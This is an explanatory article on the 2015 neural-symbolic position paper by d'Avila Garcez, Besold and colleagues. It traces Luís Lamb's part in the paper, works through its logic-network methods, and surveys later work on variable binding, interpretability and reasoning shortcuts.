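# Luís Lamb and the 2015 paper "Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning: Contributions and Challenges"

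## How the paper came about and what Lamb contributed

*Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning: Contributions and Challenges* (2015), by d'Avila Garcez, Besold and colleagues, is a four-page position paper on the old problem of building a single artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from examples, as neural networks do, and also draws logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The ten authors wrote it to sum up a week-long seminar held in Germany in September 2014, and presented it at a symposium at Stanford University in March 2015. They review what researchers had achieved in representing logic inside neural networks and set out the problems they saw ahead. Their field was then called neural-symbolic AI, now usually spelled neurosymbolic.

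Luís Lamb, a Brazilian computer scientist, is the eighth of the paper's ten authors. In 2015 he was a professor at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) in Porto Alegre, and he was the only author who worked outside Europe and North America. His research information page, *Luís C. Lamb*, lists a 2000 doctorate from Imperial College London, where Dov Gabbay and Krysia Broda supervised his thesis on the proof theory of conditional logic. Both supervisors also wrote with the paper's first author, Artur d'Avila Garcez of City University London, so Lamb and Garcez had worked with the same logicians. By about 2011 Lamb was an associate professor and deputy dean of his university's Institute of Informatics, according to his ICSE 2011 conference profile, *Luis Lamb*. In October 2011 he became the institute's acting director, according to Instituto de Informática UFRGS's *Newsletter*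 (2011).

The paper has ten authors and no note on who wrote what. Lamb's share has to be reconstructed from indirect evidence: the seminar's programme and report, the paper's references, and some sentences that appear in more than one document.

### Learning and reasoning, and the people who studied them

A neural network consists of simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. To train the network, a program feeds it an example, compares the output with the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Such methods are called connectionist in the older literature. They cope well with noisy data, but the trained network stores what it has learned as a large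 collection of numbers, and a person can't read a fact such as "horses are animals" from them.

Symbolic reasoning starts from statements of that kind and applies fixed rules of inference to them. Daniel Silver of Acadia University in Canada, another of the ten authors, gave a small example in the report of the 2014 seminar. D'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues published that report as *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, almost the same title as the paper's. In Silver's example, a reasoner can conclude "if A, then D" from "if A or B, then C" and "if C, then D". The conclusion holds whatever the letters stand for, and anyone can check the steps. IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, described the assumption behind such work in a 2015 call for papers: an agent's knowledge is stated explicitly, and a general-purpose reasoning engine can work on it in any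 domain. But a person or a program has to supply the statements. Silver wanted a network to learn the first two rules from examples and then pass a test on the third, which is a small version of what the whole field aims to do.

Silver's letters belong to propositional logic, where the smallest unit is a whole statement, true or false. First-order logic also represents the parts of a statement, using variables, relations and the quantifiers "all" and "some". It can express "for every x, if x is a horse, then x is an animal", or "x rides y". With 100 riders and 100 horses, propositional logic needs a separate letter for each of the 10,000 possible pairings, and another 100 letters for each additional horse. First-order logic needs one relation and two variables. To reason this way, a network must keep track of which rider x currently stands for and which horse y stands for. Researchers call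 this variable binding, and in 2015 the ten authors still counted it among the field's central difficulties. Most neural-symbolic work up to then had used propositional logic.

When AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, announced the Stanford symposium, it gave a brief history of the split between symbolic and statistical research. Work on knowledge representation was mainly symbolic in the 1980s, but symbolic methods then fell out of favour and statistical ones largely replaced them. Symbolic systems handled crisp rules well but fuzzy concepts badly, while statistical and neural systems could represent fuzzy concepts but could hardly reason with them. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues likewise describe three decades in which largely separate groups developed the two approaches, with a small neural-symbolic community working between them for the last two. They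 also point to a neighbouring field, statistical relational learning, which combines logic with probabilistic models instead of neural networks. The third author, Luc De Raedt of KU Leuven, came from that field.

Tsvi Achler of IBM wrote in the seminar report by d'Avila Garcez and colleagues that participants from neural networks and from logic meant different things by the word "symbolic", even though they had travelled to Germany to close the gap between the two fields. A discussion group spent a Tuesday afternoon on the matter, but Achler wrote that it "was not fully solved".

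### From Dagstuhl to Stanford

The seminar grew out of NeSy (short for neural-symbolic), a series of one-day workshops that began in Edinburgh in 2005 and met every year at a large AI conference. By the tenth year, some of the regulars wanted more than a day. Garcez, Marco Gori of the University of Siena, Pascal Hitzler of Wright State University in Ohio, and Lamb organised a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Wadern, Germany, from 14 to 19 September 2014. Schloss Dagstuhl's announcement, *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, lists 39 participants.

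The organisers wanted to use computer vision as a test case for combining the two kinds of method. They expected the week to produce a "neural-symbolic manifesto", a shared challenge on big data and a framework for evaluation. They wanted the framework because they considered the lack of systematic evaluation one of the field's most serious drawbacks. The four-page paper is the closest thing to a manifesto that the seminar report mentions.

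All ten of the paper's authors are on the list of participants. Besides Garcez, De Raedt, Hitzler, Lamb and Silver, they were Tarek Besold and Kai-Uwe Kühnberger of the University of Osnabrück, Peter Földiák of St Andrews, Thomas Icard of Stanford and Risto Miikkulainen of the University of Texas at Austin. Gori is not on the list, which may be why he is the only organiser who is not an author.

When the seminar closed, AAAI was already calling for submissions to its spring symposium on knowledge representation and reasoning. They could be up to four pages long and were due on 10 October 2014, exactly three weeks later. Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts chaired the symposium with Evgeniy Gabrilovich, Ramanathan Guha and Kevin Murphy, all researchers at Google. The chairs thought it was time to reopen the 1980s debate over symbols and networks, because there were now huge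 symbolic knowledge bases such as Freebase, and deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, had advanced rapidly. They set aside the last day for drawing up a joint research agenda and a list of tasks for measuring progress.

The paper's argument fills three pages, and a fourth holds the acknowledgements and references. In that space it covers knowledge representation, the storage and reuse of learned knowledge, analogy, brain imaging and applications, so most results get only a clause and a citation. It is an overview for outsiders, who were its likely audience. The dblp bibliographic listing *AAAI Spring Symposia 2015* (2015) has 23 papers under this symposium, most of them by people who took no part in the Dagstuhl week. Garcez is the only one of the ten authors with a second paper there.

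### What can be traced to Lamb

Lamb's part in the seminar is the best documented part of the story. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's final programme, *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, he shared the Monday welcome with the other organisers and chaired the Tuesday and Wednesday mornings. The Tuesday session included Silver's talk on lifelong machine learning and two talks by Jerry Feldman of Berkeley, one of them on the binding problem. On Thursday Lamb led a discussion group on reasoning about uncertainty, titled "Probabilities or Belief Revision, Deep Networks or Nonmonotonic Logic". (Belief revision studies how to change one's beliefs when new information contradicts them; nonmonotonic logics let a reasoner withdraw a conclusion on learning more.) On Friday he chaired the closing session, which gave 75 minutes to feedback, follow-up meetings and publications. The programme lists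 no talk by him.

Either the programme or the participant list is not fully accurate. The programme has Gori giving part of the welcome and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, speaking on the Friday, but neither is on the list of those who attended. Still, if the participants discussed a joint paper for a deadline three weeks away, the obvious place to do it was the closing session on publications, which Lamb chaired. The seminar report contains no minutes to confirm this. Garcez chaired the half-hour session just before the closing one, "What have we learned? Setting benchmarks and challenges", which is much closer to the paper's subject.

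Lamb's own discussion group, on uncertainty, left little trace. The report by d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, which Lamb co-edited, summarizes six working sessions but not that one, and the terms "belief revision" and "nonmonotonic" do not appear in the paper. By contrast, the report does summarize the session of Silver's group, on the consolidation of learned knowledge, and that subject became one of the paper's four headings.

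The report also links Lamb to the paper through shared text. Its editors call the paper a companion to their own list of open problems, and the two overlap heavily. Both contain a passage on modal logics (logics with operators such as "necessarily" or "agent A knows that"), and both use the phrase "sweet spot" for the balance these logics strike between expressive power and the computation they require. The paper's closing praise of neural-symbolic computation matches the summary that Lamb and the other three organisers signed, but its paragraph on applications closely resembles the abstract of Garcez's talk. These overlaps don't establish who wrote which passage, because the report refers to the paper as forthcoming, and the editors could as easily have borrowed from a finished draft as the other way round.

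Some points can be traced to named people, but none to Lamb. According to the report, Icard observed that neural networks can learn whole sequences of actions, and Silver asked how a system can build up complete knowledge when each example covers only part of the possible inputs. Both points appear in the paper without the names. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues thank only Feldman, who is not an author, for helping to shape the challenges.

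The references offer something firmer. Lamb co-wrote five of the 46 works in the list:

- a 2006 article on reasoning about time and knowledge;
- a 2007 article on modal logic in neural networks;
- the 2009 book *Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Reasoning*;
- two papers from 2011, on learning temporal knowledge and on an agent that learns and reasons as it runs.

"Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning" cites these five works 13 times in three pages of text. It cites the 2009 book four times, more than any other work in the reference list. Lamb ranks third among the ten authors by number of references, after Garcez with eleven and Hitzler with six. Silver has three, and Besold, Icard and Miikkulainen have none. So Lamb's earlier research supports a good part of the paper's argument that neural networks can represent more than propositional logic. He may not have written the sentences that cite it,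 since Garcez co-authored all five works and could have written them himself.

Lamb's place as eighth author doesn't indicate how much he contributed either, because the names after Garcez are in alphabetical order. It is also unclear who presented the paper at Stanford. City University's repository entry for Garcez, Besold and colleagues (2015) lists the place and dates but no presenter.

Two of the ten co-authors, Lamb and Garcez, had already written agendas for the field, so there is no good ground for crediting the joint 2015 agenda to either. Lamb's sole-authored paper for an earlier Dagstuhl seminar, *The Grand Challenges and Myths of Neural-Symbolic Computation* (2008), set out challenges for the field, with particular attention to non-classical logics. De Raedt and Hitzler were among the editors of the seminar volume, and Silver cited the paper in his 2014 abstract, so at least three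 of the later co-authors had come across it, but the 2015 paper does not cite it. Garcez also named challenges for the field in an earlier essay, *Neurons and Symbols*, which has the word "manifesto" in its title.

Lamb does not seem to have treated the paper as one of his main works. The selected publications on his academic home page include the seminar report but not the paper. This is weak evidence, since people compile such lists for different reasons, although the list is broad enough to include an article on the statistics of soccer leagues.

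## The case for joining learning and reasoning, and the logic networks behind it

The 2015 paper's argument starts from a challenge by Leslie Valiant, the computer scientist who founded the mathematical theory of learning from examples. As d'Avila Garcez paraphrases it in his manifesto, the challenge is to reconcile the statistical nature of learning with the logical nature of reasoning. A system that met it would learn from experience and then reason from what it had learned.

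d'Avila Garcez and colleagues then turn to deep networks, which form their own internal representations of the data. In 2015 they judged these representations low-level and not yet useful for reasoning. They cite no test of this, and they were judging the networks of their day. Neural-symbolic researchers, meanwhile, had already built networks that represent several kinds of logic. The ten authors therefore saw a good chance of combining the two.

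The case rests mostly on the fact that a person can choose a network's weights so that it computes logical consequences. This doesn't mean that a network trained on data will arrive at such weights, or keep them if it starts with them. In *Fewer Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, d'Avila Garcez (2005) describes the field's plan for closing this gap. Researchers would translate known rules into a network, train it on examples, extract the revised rules, have an expert check them, and repeat the cycle. He suggests using this method in a power plant, where the network would detect a fault quickly and the extracted rules would explain it afterwards.

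"Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning: Contributions and Challenges" was a belated reply to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. In 1988 McCarthy wrote a short response to a defence of connectionism by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, accusing neural networks of "propositional fixation". He meant that networks, like propositional logic, could represent only whole statements and not a relation that could apply to any object. The paper argues that neural-symbolic systems had overcome this fixation during the previous decade, because networks could by then represent modal logic, temporal logic (the logic of "always", "next" and "until") and parts of first-order logic. Whether that answers McCarthy depends on how the networks work.

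### How a rule becomes a network

Lamb's work builds on Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming (CILP), a method that Garcez and Zaverucha introduced in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (1999). CILP turns a set of if-then rules into a network with one hidden layer. For the rule "A if B and C", the network has input units for B and C, a hidden unit for the rule and an output unit for A. Every unit's value lies between −1 and 1. In this example, 0.5 or more counts as true, −0.5 or less as false, and anything in between as unknown.

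The hidden unit gives both inputs the same weight W and subtracts a threshold θ from the weighted sum. It then puts the total, x, through the S-shaped function h(x) = 2/(1 + e^(−x)) − 1. The method prescribes both numbers:

W ≥ 2 · [ln(1 + t) − ln(1 − t)] / [M(t − 1) + t + 1]

θ = W · (1 + t)(k − 1)/2

Here t, the cut-off for truth, is 0.5, and k, the number of conditions in the rule, is 2. M is the larger of two counts, the most conditions in any one rule and the most rules that share a conclusion, so it is also 2. The smallest permitted weight is 4.394, and rounding it up to 4.4 gives a threshold of 3.3.

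| B | C | Weighted sum | After subtracting 3.3 | Hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 0.992 (true) |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −3.3 | −0.929 (false) |
| −1 | −1 | −8.8 | −12.1 | −1.000 (false) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.5005 (true) |
| 1 | −0.5 | 2.2 | −1.1 | −0.5005 (false) |

So the hidden unit exceeds 0.5 only when B and C are both true. The last two rows show why the weight is 4.394, the smallest value that still gives a definite answer when the inputs are barely definite. With a weight of 2 and a matching threshold of 1.5, two barely true inputs would produce 0.24, which counts as unknown. The output unit for A has the same weight and a threshold of 0, and passes the hidden unit's result on.

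A condition such as "not D" gets the weight −W. If several rules lead to A, the output unit's threshold drops so that any one of them is enough. To handle chains of rules, the method links each output unit back to the input unit for the same statement, and the network runs until its values stop changing. In Silver's example from the 2014 seminar, with the rules "if A or B, then C" and "if C, then D", switching on A makes C true on the first pass and D on the second. For a broad class of programs, including all those without circular rules, the network provably settles on exactly the statements that follow. However, a person supplied both rules in this case, and Silver wanted the network to learn them.

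Borges, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2011) restate the same formulas in *Learning and Representing Temporal Knowledge in Recurrent Networks*. The cut-off t must be greater than (M − 1)/(M + 1), or the formula for W breaks down, but their manuscript misprints the numerator as 1 − M. A rule with ten conditions needs a cut-off above 0.81, and a rule with a hundred needs one above 0.98. The S-curve is nearly flat at such values, so standard training changes the weights very little, and a network that represents long rules faithfully is likely to learn slowly. The proof also covers only the weights that the formula sets. Once training has changed them, someone has to extract the rules again to find out what the network now computes.

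### A network for each possible world

Lamb's own contribution begins with modal logic. Its formulas are true or false at "possible worlds", which may stand for moments in time or for situations an agent can't rule out. An accessibility relation specifies which worlds count as possible from each world. "Necessarily q" is true at a world if q is true at every world accessible from it, and "possibly q" is true if q is true at one or more of them.

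In 2002 d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay, in *A Connectionist Inductive Learning System for Modal Logic Programming*, gave each world its own CILP network and used links between the networks to represent "necessarily" and "possibly". "Necessarily q" in world 1 activates q in every accessible world, and q in all of those worlds activates "necessarily q" in world 1 through a hidden "and" unit. "Possibly q" activates q in one accessible world, chosen by the builder, and q in any accessible world activates "possibly q" through an "or" unit. The two units differ only in their thresholds. With links from two worlds and a cut-off of 0.5, a threshold of 0.75 produces an "and", because two true signals add up to at least 1, while one true and one false signal add up to at most 0.5. A threshold of −0.75 produces an "or".

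Their example has three worlds, with worlds 2 and 3 accessible from world 1. The statement s is true in world 2. World 1 has two rules, "if possibly s, then r" and "if r, then necessarily q". The signal from s in world 2 makes "possibly s" true in world 1. The two rules then make r and "necessarily q" true there, so q is true in worlds 2 and 3. A further rule in world 3, "if q, then possibly p", should then produce "possibly p". (They print "possibly s" there, apparently by mistake, and Garcez repeated it in 2005.) D'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay proved that such a set of networks computes what the modal rules imply. The 2015 paper cites their journal version, *Connectionist modal logic*. *A Connectionist Model for Constructive Modal Reasoning* (Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay, 2005) extended the approach to intuitionistic logic, which ties truth to having a proof.

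In 2005, d'Avila Garcez argued that this does answer McCarthy. The links between networks encode a relation, accessibility, and the logician Moshe Vardi had shown that propositional modal logic corresponds to a part of first-order logic with only two variables. Vardi called the modal operators "nothing but a limited form of quantifiers".

The reply is logically sound, but the networks can do less than it suggests. When the worlds are fixed in advance, "necessarily q in world 1" means the same as "q in world 2 and q in world 3", which an ordinary propositional network can represent. The translation even begins by renaming each modal statement as a new propositional letter. A fourth world needs a fourth network with its own copy of q, much as every new horse in the earlier example needed a hundred new letters. Garcez conceded part of this in the same essay, writing that the method can't handle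 infinite domains because it copies concepts. The networks therefore encode one relation but can't apply it to an object that nobody has built into them, and this limit was the more damaging half of McCarthy's complaint.

### The muddy children

The main demonstration of this work, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's 2003 paper *Reasoning about Time and Knowledge in Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems*, adds reasoning about knowledge and time. It addresses the muddy children puzzle, a standard test for logics of knowledge. Some children in a group have mud on their faces, and each child can see the others' faces but not her own. A caretaker announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks several times whether any child knows if she herself is muddy. The children always answer truthfully and at the same time.

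Suppose there are three children, all of them muddy. Child 1's network contains four rules. She knows that she is muddy if she knows any of the following:

- at least one child is muddy, and children 2 and 3 are both clean;
- at least two are muddy, and child 2 is clean;
- at least two are muddy, and child 3 is clean;
- at least three are muddy.

In the first round, child 1 sees two muddy faces, so none of the rules applies and she answers no. The other two are in the same position. Under a rule about time, if nobody knows in round one, then in round two child 1 knows that at least two children are muddy. That still doesn't help, because she sees no clean face, and everyone answers no again. In round three, a second rule about time lets her conclude that at least three are muddy. The last rule on the list then applies, and all three children answer yes. If child 3 had been clean, the other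 two would have seen that and answered yes in round two.

The full model has a network for each child in each round, nine in all. Links between the children's networks represent what they see, so that "child 2 is muddy" in one network activates "child 1 knows that child 2 is muddy" in another. Links from one round to the next represent the rules about time.

The networks give the right answers, but the clever part of the puzzle is working out what the children can learn from a round of noes. A lone muddy child would have seen only clean faces and said yes at once, so if nobody says yes, at least two must be muddy. Garcez and Lamb did that reasoning themselves and wrote the result into the rules about time. They stress that standard methods can train each network, but they support their solution with a proof sketch and no training run. The puzzle is therefore good evidence that networks can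 represent reasoning about knowledge and time, but no evidence that they can learn it.

### Two tests with data

Two papers from 2011 did involve learning. Both build on a temporal model from *A Connectionist Cognitive Model for Temporal Synchronisation and Learning*, a 2007 paper by Lamb (first author), Borges and d'Avila Garcez.

Borges and colleagues worked on a simulated pump that keeps a mine from flooding. Its state consists of three facts: whether methane is critical, whether the water is high and whether the pump is on. Six signals set these facts to true or false. The researchers generated 1,000 input-output patterns from a written description of the pump and used them to train a recurrent network, which can learn sequences because it feeds earlier values back in as inputs. The network started without any rules, and the rules extracted after training resembled the original description.

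They then added a safety requirement that the pump must never be on while methane is critical and the water is high. A model checker, a program that searches for sequences of events that break a requirement, found such a sequence. They changed its last step so that the pump stayed off, trained the network on the corrected sequence, extracted the rules and ran the checker again. Once they had corrected three sequences in this way, the requirement held.

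This example runs the whole cycle of inserting, learning and extracting, and the model checker tests it independently. But the system has only eight possible states, and the three counter-examples cover all three states that are a single switch away from the forbidden one. The network generalised a little, since what it learned about turning on the pump applied however the methane and water had reached their levels, but it needed a separate counter-example for each way into the forbidden state. The authors also acknowledge that they couldn't fully automate converting counter-examples into training data, and that extraction remained the bottleneck.

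de Penning, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Agent for Online Learning and Reasoning*, used messier data. Lamb was the third of its four authors. Five students each drove five scenarios in a Dutch driving simulator, which recorded 43 measurements every 30 milliseconds. Three instructors then scored the drives from 0 to 100 on five skills, such as vehicle control and safe driving. The network was a recurrent version of a restricted Boltzmann machine, which learns how probable different combinations of values are, and each of its hidden units stood for a rule.

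One of their rules shows what the combination could offer. A car counts as approaching an intersection if it is moving towards it and has come within a distance x. An instructor can state the rule but would struggle to put a number on x, which the network can estimate from how people drive. De Penning and colleagues plotted the network's scores alongside the instructors' and concluded that it had learned to assess drivers. They had only five drivers, so it is unclear how well the network would assess others. The CILP proof also doesn't cover this network, because its builders fit the weights to the rules by training instead of calculating them from a formula.

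### Why the authors favoured intermediate logics

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues are frank about the weak points. Several groups had gone beyond the usual propositional logic and built networks for first-order logic, but these worked only "in limited proof-of-concept settings or small examples", and attempts to get useful performance out of them had failed. That sits awkwardly with the same authors' statement, one page earlier, that the field had overcome propositional fixation.

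D'Avila Garcez illustrates the difficulty with the rule that if a number isn't even, the next number is. The rule has a separate instance for every natural number, so CILP would need infinitely many units to represent it. Sebastian Bader, Hitzler and Steffen Hölldobler got around this by encoding an endless list of true and false values in the digits of real numbers. In principle, a network using this encoding can approximate a first-order program arbitrarily closely. In practice, a computer stores only a limited number of digits, and statements far down the list depend on the least significant digits. Guillame-Bert, Broda and d'Avila Garcez (2010) also used a numerical encoding, turning logical terms into vectors of numbers in *First order Logic Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*.

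The ten authors therefore suggest logics that lie between propositional and first-order logic. They name modal logic, methods that convert first-order problems into propositional ones, and description logics, which define categories and the relations between them. They argue that modal logic expresses more than propositional logic but is still decidable, meaning that some procedure can always determine in finite time whether a conclusion follows. Full first-order logic has no such procedure. They add that modal logics are modular, that deep networks also represent knowledge in a modular way, and that the two facts "may be related".

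That last suggestion is only an analogy. The modules in connectionist modal logic are worlds, each with its own copy of the same statements. The closest thing to modules in a deep network is its layers, and later layers are meant to represent different and more abstract things than earlier ones. Moving from one world to another doesn't make anything more abstract. The paper offers no theorem or experiment to connect the two, and it acknowledges that nobody fully understood how deep networks form abstractions. Fibring, another technique it mentions, would have been a closer match. It nests one network inside another, so that activity in the outer network changes the weights of the inner one, and it was designed for building up levels.

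Decidability is a better reason, though it has little to do with deep networks. If someone extracts modal rules from a trained network and wants to know what follows from them in general, a decidable logic guarantees that a computer can find the answer. Decidability doesn't matter while the network is running, because with a fixed, finite set of worlds and statements, a computer can answer even first-order questions by checking every case. Propositional logic is also decidable, so decidability is not a reason to choose modal logic over it.

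Garcez made the strongest argument for modal logic in 2005, but the joint paper leaves it out. "Necessarily" and "possibly" provide a limited "all" and "some" through fixed links, so the network never has to track which object a variable stands for. That would suit shallow and deep networks alike. Researchers are still pursuing the idea. *Modal Logical Neural Networks* (2025) presents a framework for reasoning over possible worlds that lets users impose modal rules on a model's behaviour. Ten years after the Stanford symposium, the paper describes fitting such logics into models that learn as a challenge that is still open.

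## The research agenda and how it has fared

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues number three problems that the Dagstuhl discussions had left them with:

1. How does a learner find structure? It could search through candidate rules and test each one against the examples, as inductive logic programming does, or it could adjust connection weights a little at a time.
2. How does a learner get from particular cases to general symbolic rules? The authors call this process crucial and poorly understood. They hoped that modular networks, and methods for putting rules into networks and getting them out again, would shed light on it.
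3. How can anyone extract what a large network knows in a compact, expressive form? Extraction took too much computation, and this held back explanation as well as the reuse of knowledge in later tasks.

"Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning: Contributions and Challenges" sets out research opportunities in representation, consolidation, transfer and application. Much of the progress since 2015 has come from people studying deep networks with no logic built into them. Neurosymbolic researchers have found a fault in their own systems that the paper doesn't mention.

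### Representation: variables, actions and brains

In discussing representation, Lamb and his co-authors put variable binding at the centre. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tested whether a network can learn variable binding without a mechanism built in for it. They generated 500,000 programs of 17 lines each. Every line but the last gives a letter a value, either a digit or another letter, as in "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j". The last line names one letter, whose value the network must give. For w, the network has to go from w to j, j to k and k to 2, while ignoring assignments that lead elsewhere. The network was a fairly small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

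For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the network used a crude shortcut, giving the digit on the first or second line, where the long chains in these programs tend to start. Much later, it passed 99.9% on programs held back from training, regardless of the answer's position or the chain's length.

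To find out how, Wu and colleagues paired each program with a copy that started from a different digit, and moved pieces of the network's internal activity from one run to the other. If moving a piece changed the answer to the other digit, that piece was carrying the value. In most programs the digit travelled along the chain of assignments. It was carried by a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, and one of them served two different steps of the chain. The network never fully dropped its early trick, but built its general method on top of it and overrode the trick only where necessary.

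So gradual weight changes alone can produce a general method, and researchers can watch it appear. This is progress, made without neurosymbolic methods, on how learners find structure and general rules. But the task was small. Every letter and digit in the test also appeared in training, no chain in training or testing was longer than four steps, and "j = k" is much simpler than "x rides y" or a rule about all horses. The result partly solves variable binding and the first two numbered problems.

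"Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning: Contributions and Challenges" also called for a logical description of what networks do. Some networks could already learn whole sequences of actions, and propositional dynamic logic has formulas for what holds after a sequence of actions has run. The paper proposed extracting these formulas from networks that simulate an activity. For the mine pump, one formula might be "after methane turns critical and the controller responds, the pump is off". Wu and colleagues did recover a sequence of internal steps from a trained network, but they describe it in terms of attention heads, and a reasoning program can't use that description. Extracting such steps as logical formulas still looks like an open problem.

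Lamb and his co-authors also asked how activity spread over many neurons in the brain gives rise to language and logical reasoning. They expected better analysis of brain scans to help, and named the effect of context, such as the earlier words in a sentence, as a major challenge. This question is still open too, and there is reason to be warier of scans than they were. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which mainly criticizes research on artificial networks, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues list other weaknesses of brain imaging, including small samples and the fact that a brain region rarely serves just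 one mental function.

### Reading a large network

In 2015, knowledge extraction usually meant turning a network into rules. In the simplest version, a program finds the combinations of inputs that switch a unit on, writes each one as an if-then rule and simplifies the result. Twenty true-or-false inputs have more than a million combinations, so the approach suited small systems such as the pump controller. However, the extracted rules were precise enough for a model checker to test.

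Interpretability researchers now work on networks with billions of weights, and they mostly look for descriptions in words. For years many of them thought single neurons were a poor place to look, because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was largely mistaken. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, and about 7% more had two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

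Cammarata thinks much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons gradually extending what they detect to related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and accepts that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a model's output. In the cases they sampled at Anthropic, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model has triggers that look unrelated, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but its effect is simply to promote the word "John". Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many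 neurons, most of which represent something related to it. Their 1% can't be used to check Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could do several unrelated jobs on different occasions without ever doing two at once.

Plausible descriptions need testing because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, several popular interpretability methods can produce them even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested short descriptions that AI agents wrote of neurons in one Qwen model. Given a description, a second model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages that made the neuron fire, though using random text makes this a fairly easy test. In a harder test, the descriptions let a model simulate a neuron's strong activity word by word, well enough to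 undo 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Some neurons remained mixed.

Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep the rise in error within that same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for a single token (a word or part of a word) rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

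This number matters more than the 90% for the problem the ten authors set, because they wanted descriptions compact enough to reason with. A list of 286,000 sentences for one word is too long for that, even if every sentence is accurate, and nobody can run a model checker on it. Researchers have partly met the goal of knowledge extraction. They can now describe the parts of networks far larger than any the authors dealt with, using methods that draw little on neural-symbolic rule extraction, but they don't yet have a short description of the whole.

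### Right answers from wrong concepts

Neurosymbolic systems ought to avoid this difficulty, because their designers choose the concepts and rules in advance. In a common design, a network turns an image into named concepts, and a logical program computes the answer from them. Training usually corrects only the answer, not the concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review the reasoning shortcuts that can result, in which a system follows the rules and gives the right answers but attaches the wrong concepts to its inputs.

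Their example uses images of handwritten digits and the rule that the answer is the sum. Suppose there are just two training examples, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The network classifies each image separately. It could learn either of these assignments:

| Image | Intended value | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |

Both assignments give the sums 9 and 5. There are ten ways to split 9 between the first two images and six ways to split 5 between the other two, so 60 assignments fit the examples, and 59 of them are wrong. Two more examples rule out all the wrong ones. If two 5s add up to 10, a 5 must count as 5, so a 4 must count as 4. If a 5 and a 3 add up to 8, a 3 must then count as 3, so a 2 must count as 2.

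More data doesn't always prevent shortcuts. Addition has none if the examples cover every pair of digits and the same network classifies each image separately. Two 7s have to make 14, so the network can't treat a 7 as anything else. But a network that takes in both images at once can report the left and right digits in swapped positions without changing the sum. If the rule instead gives 0 when two binary digits are equal and 1 when they differ, even a network that classifies each digit separately can swap 0 and 1 throughout without changing any answers. Wang and colleagues proved the general condition for avoiding shortcuts in 2023. Marconato and colleagues explain that, for a network that classifies items one at a time, the rule must give a different answer for each concept when every item in the input is the same.

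For a given set of rules and data, all the neurosymbolic designs that Marconato and colleagues analyse have the same fixed misassignments, so switching designs does not remove them. A designer can, however, look for shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a procedure that searches for every unintended assignment consistent with the rules. In their opening example, a network must match four kinds of image to the digits 0 to 3, using each digit once. The digits for the first and fourth images must add up to 3, and so must those for the second and third. Eight assignments satisfy these rules. Labelling the first image leaves two, and also labelling the second leaves one.

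The check is coNP-complete. A wrong assignment is easy to verify once someone has found it, but nobody knows a fast general method for proving that there are none, so large sets of rules may be impractical to check.

The assumption that the network uses each digit once is a further problem. Another of their examples has four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If the five digits must all get different values, only the correct assignment fits. But nothing forces a network to give them different values, and one that reads a 2 as a 3, a 3 as a 2 and a 4 as a 3 still gets every sum right. The procedure of Takemura and colleagues can also run without the assumption, which is safer.

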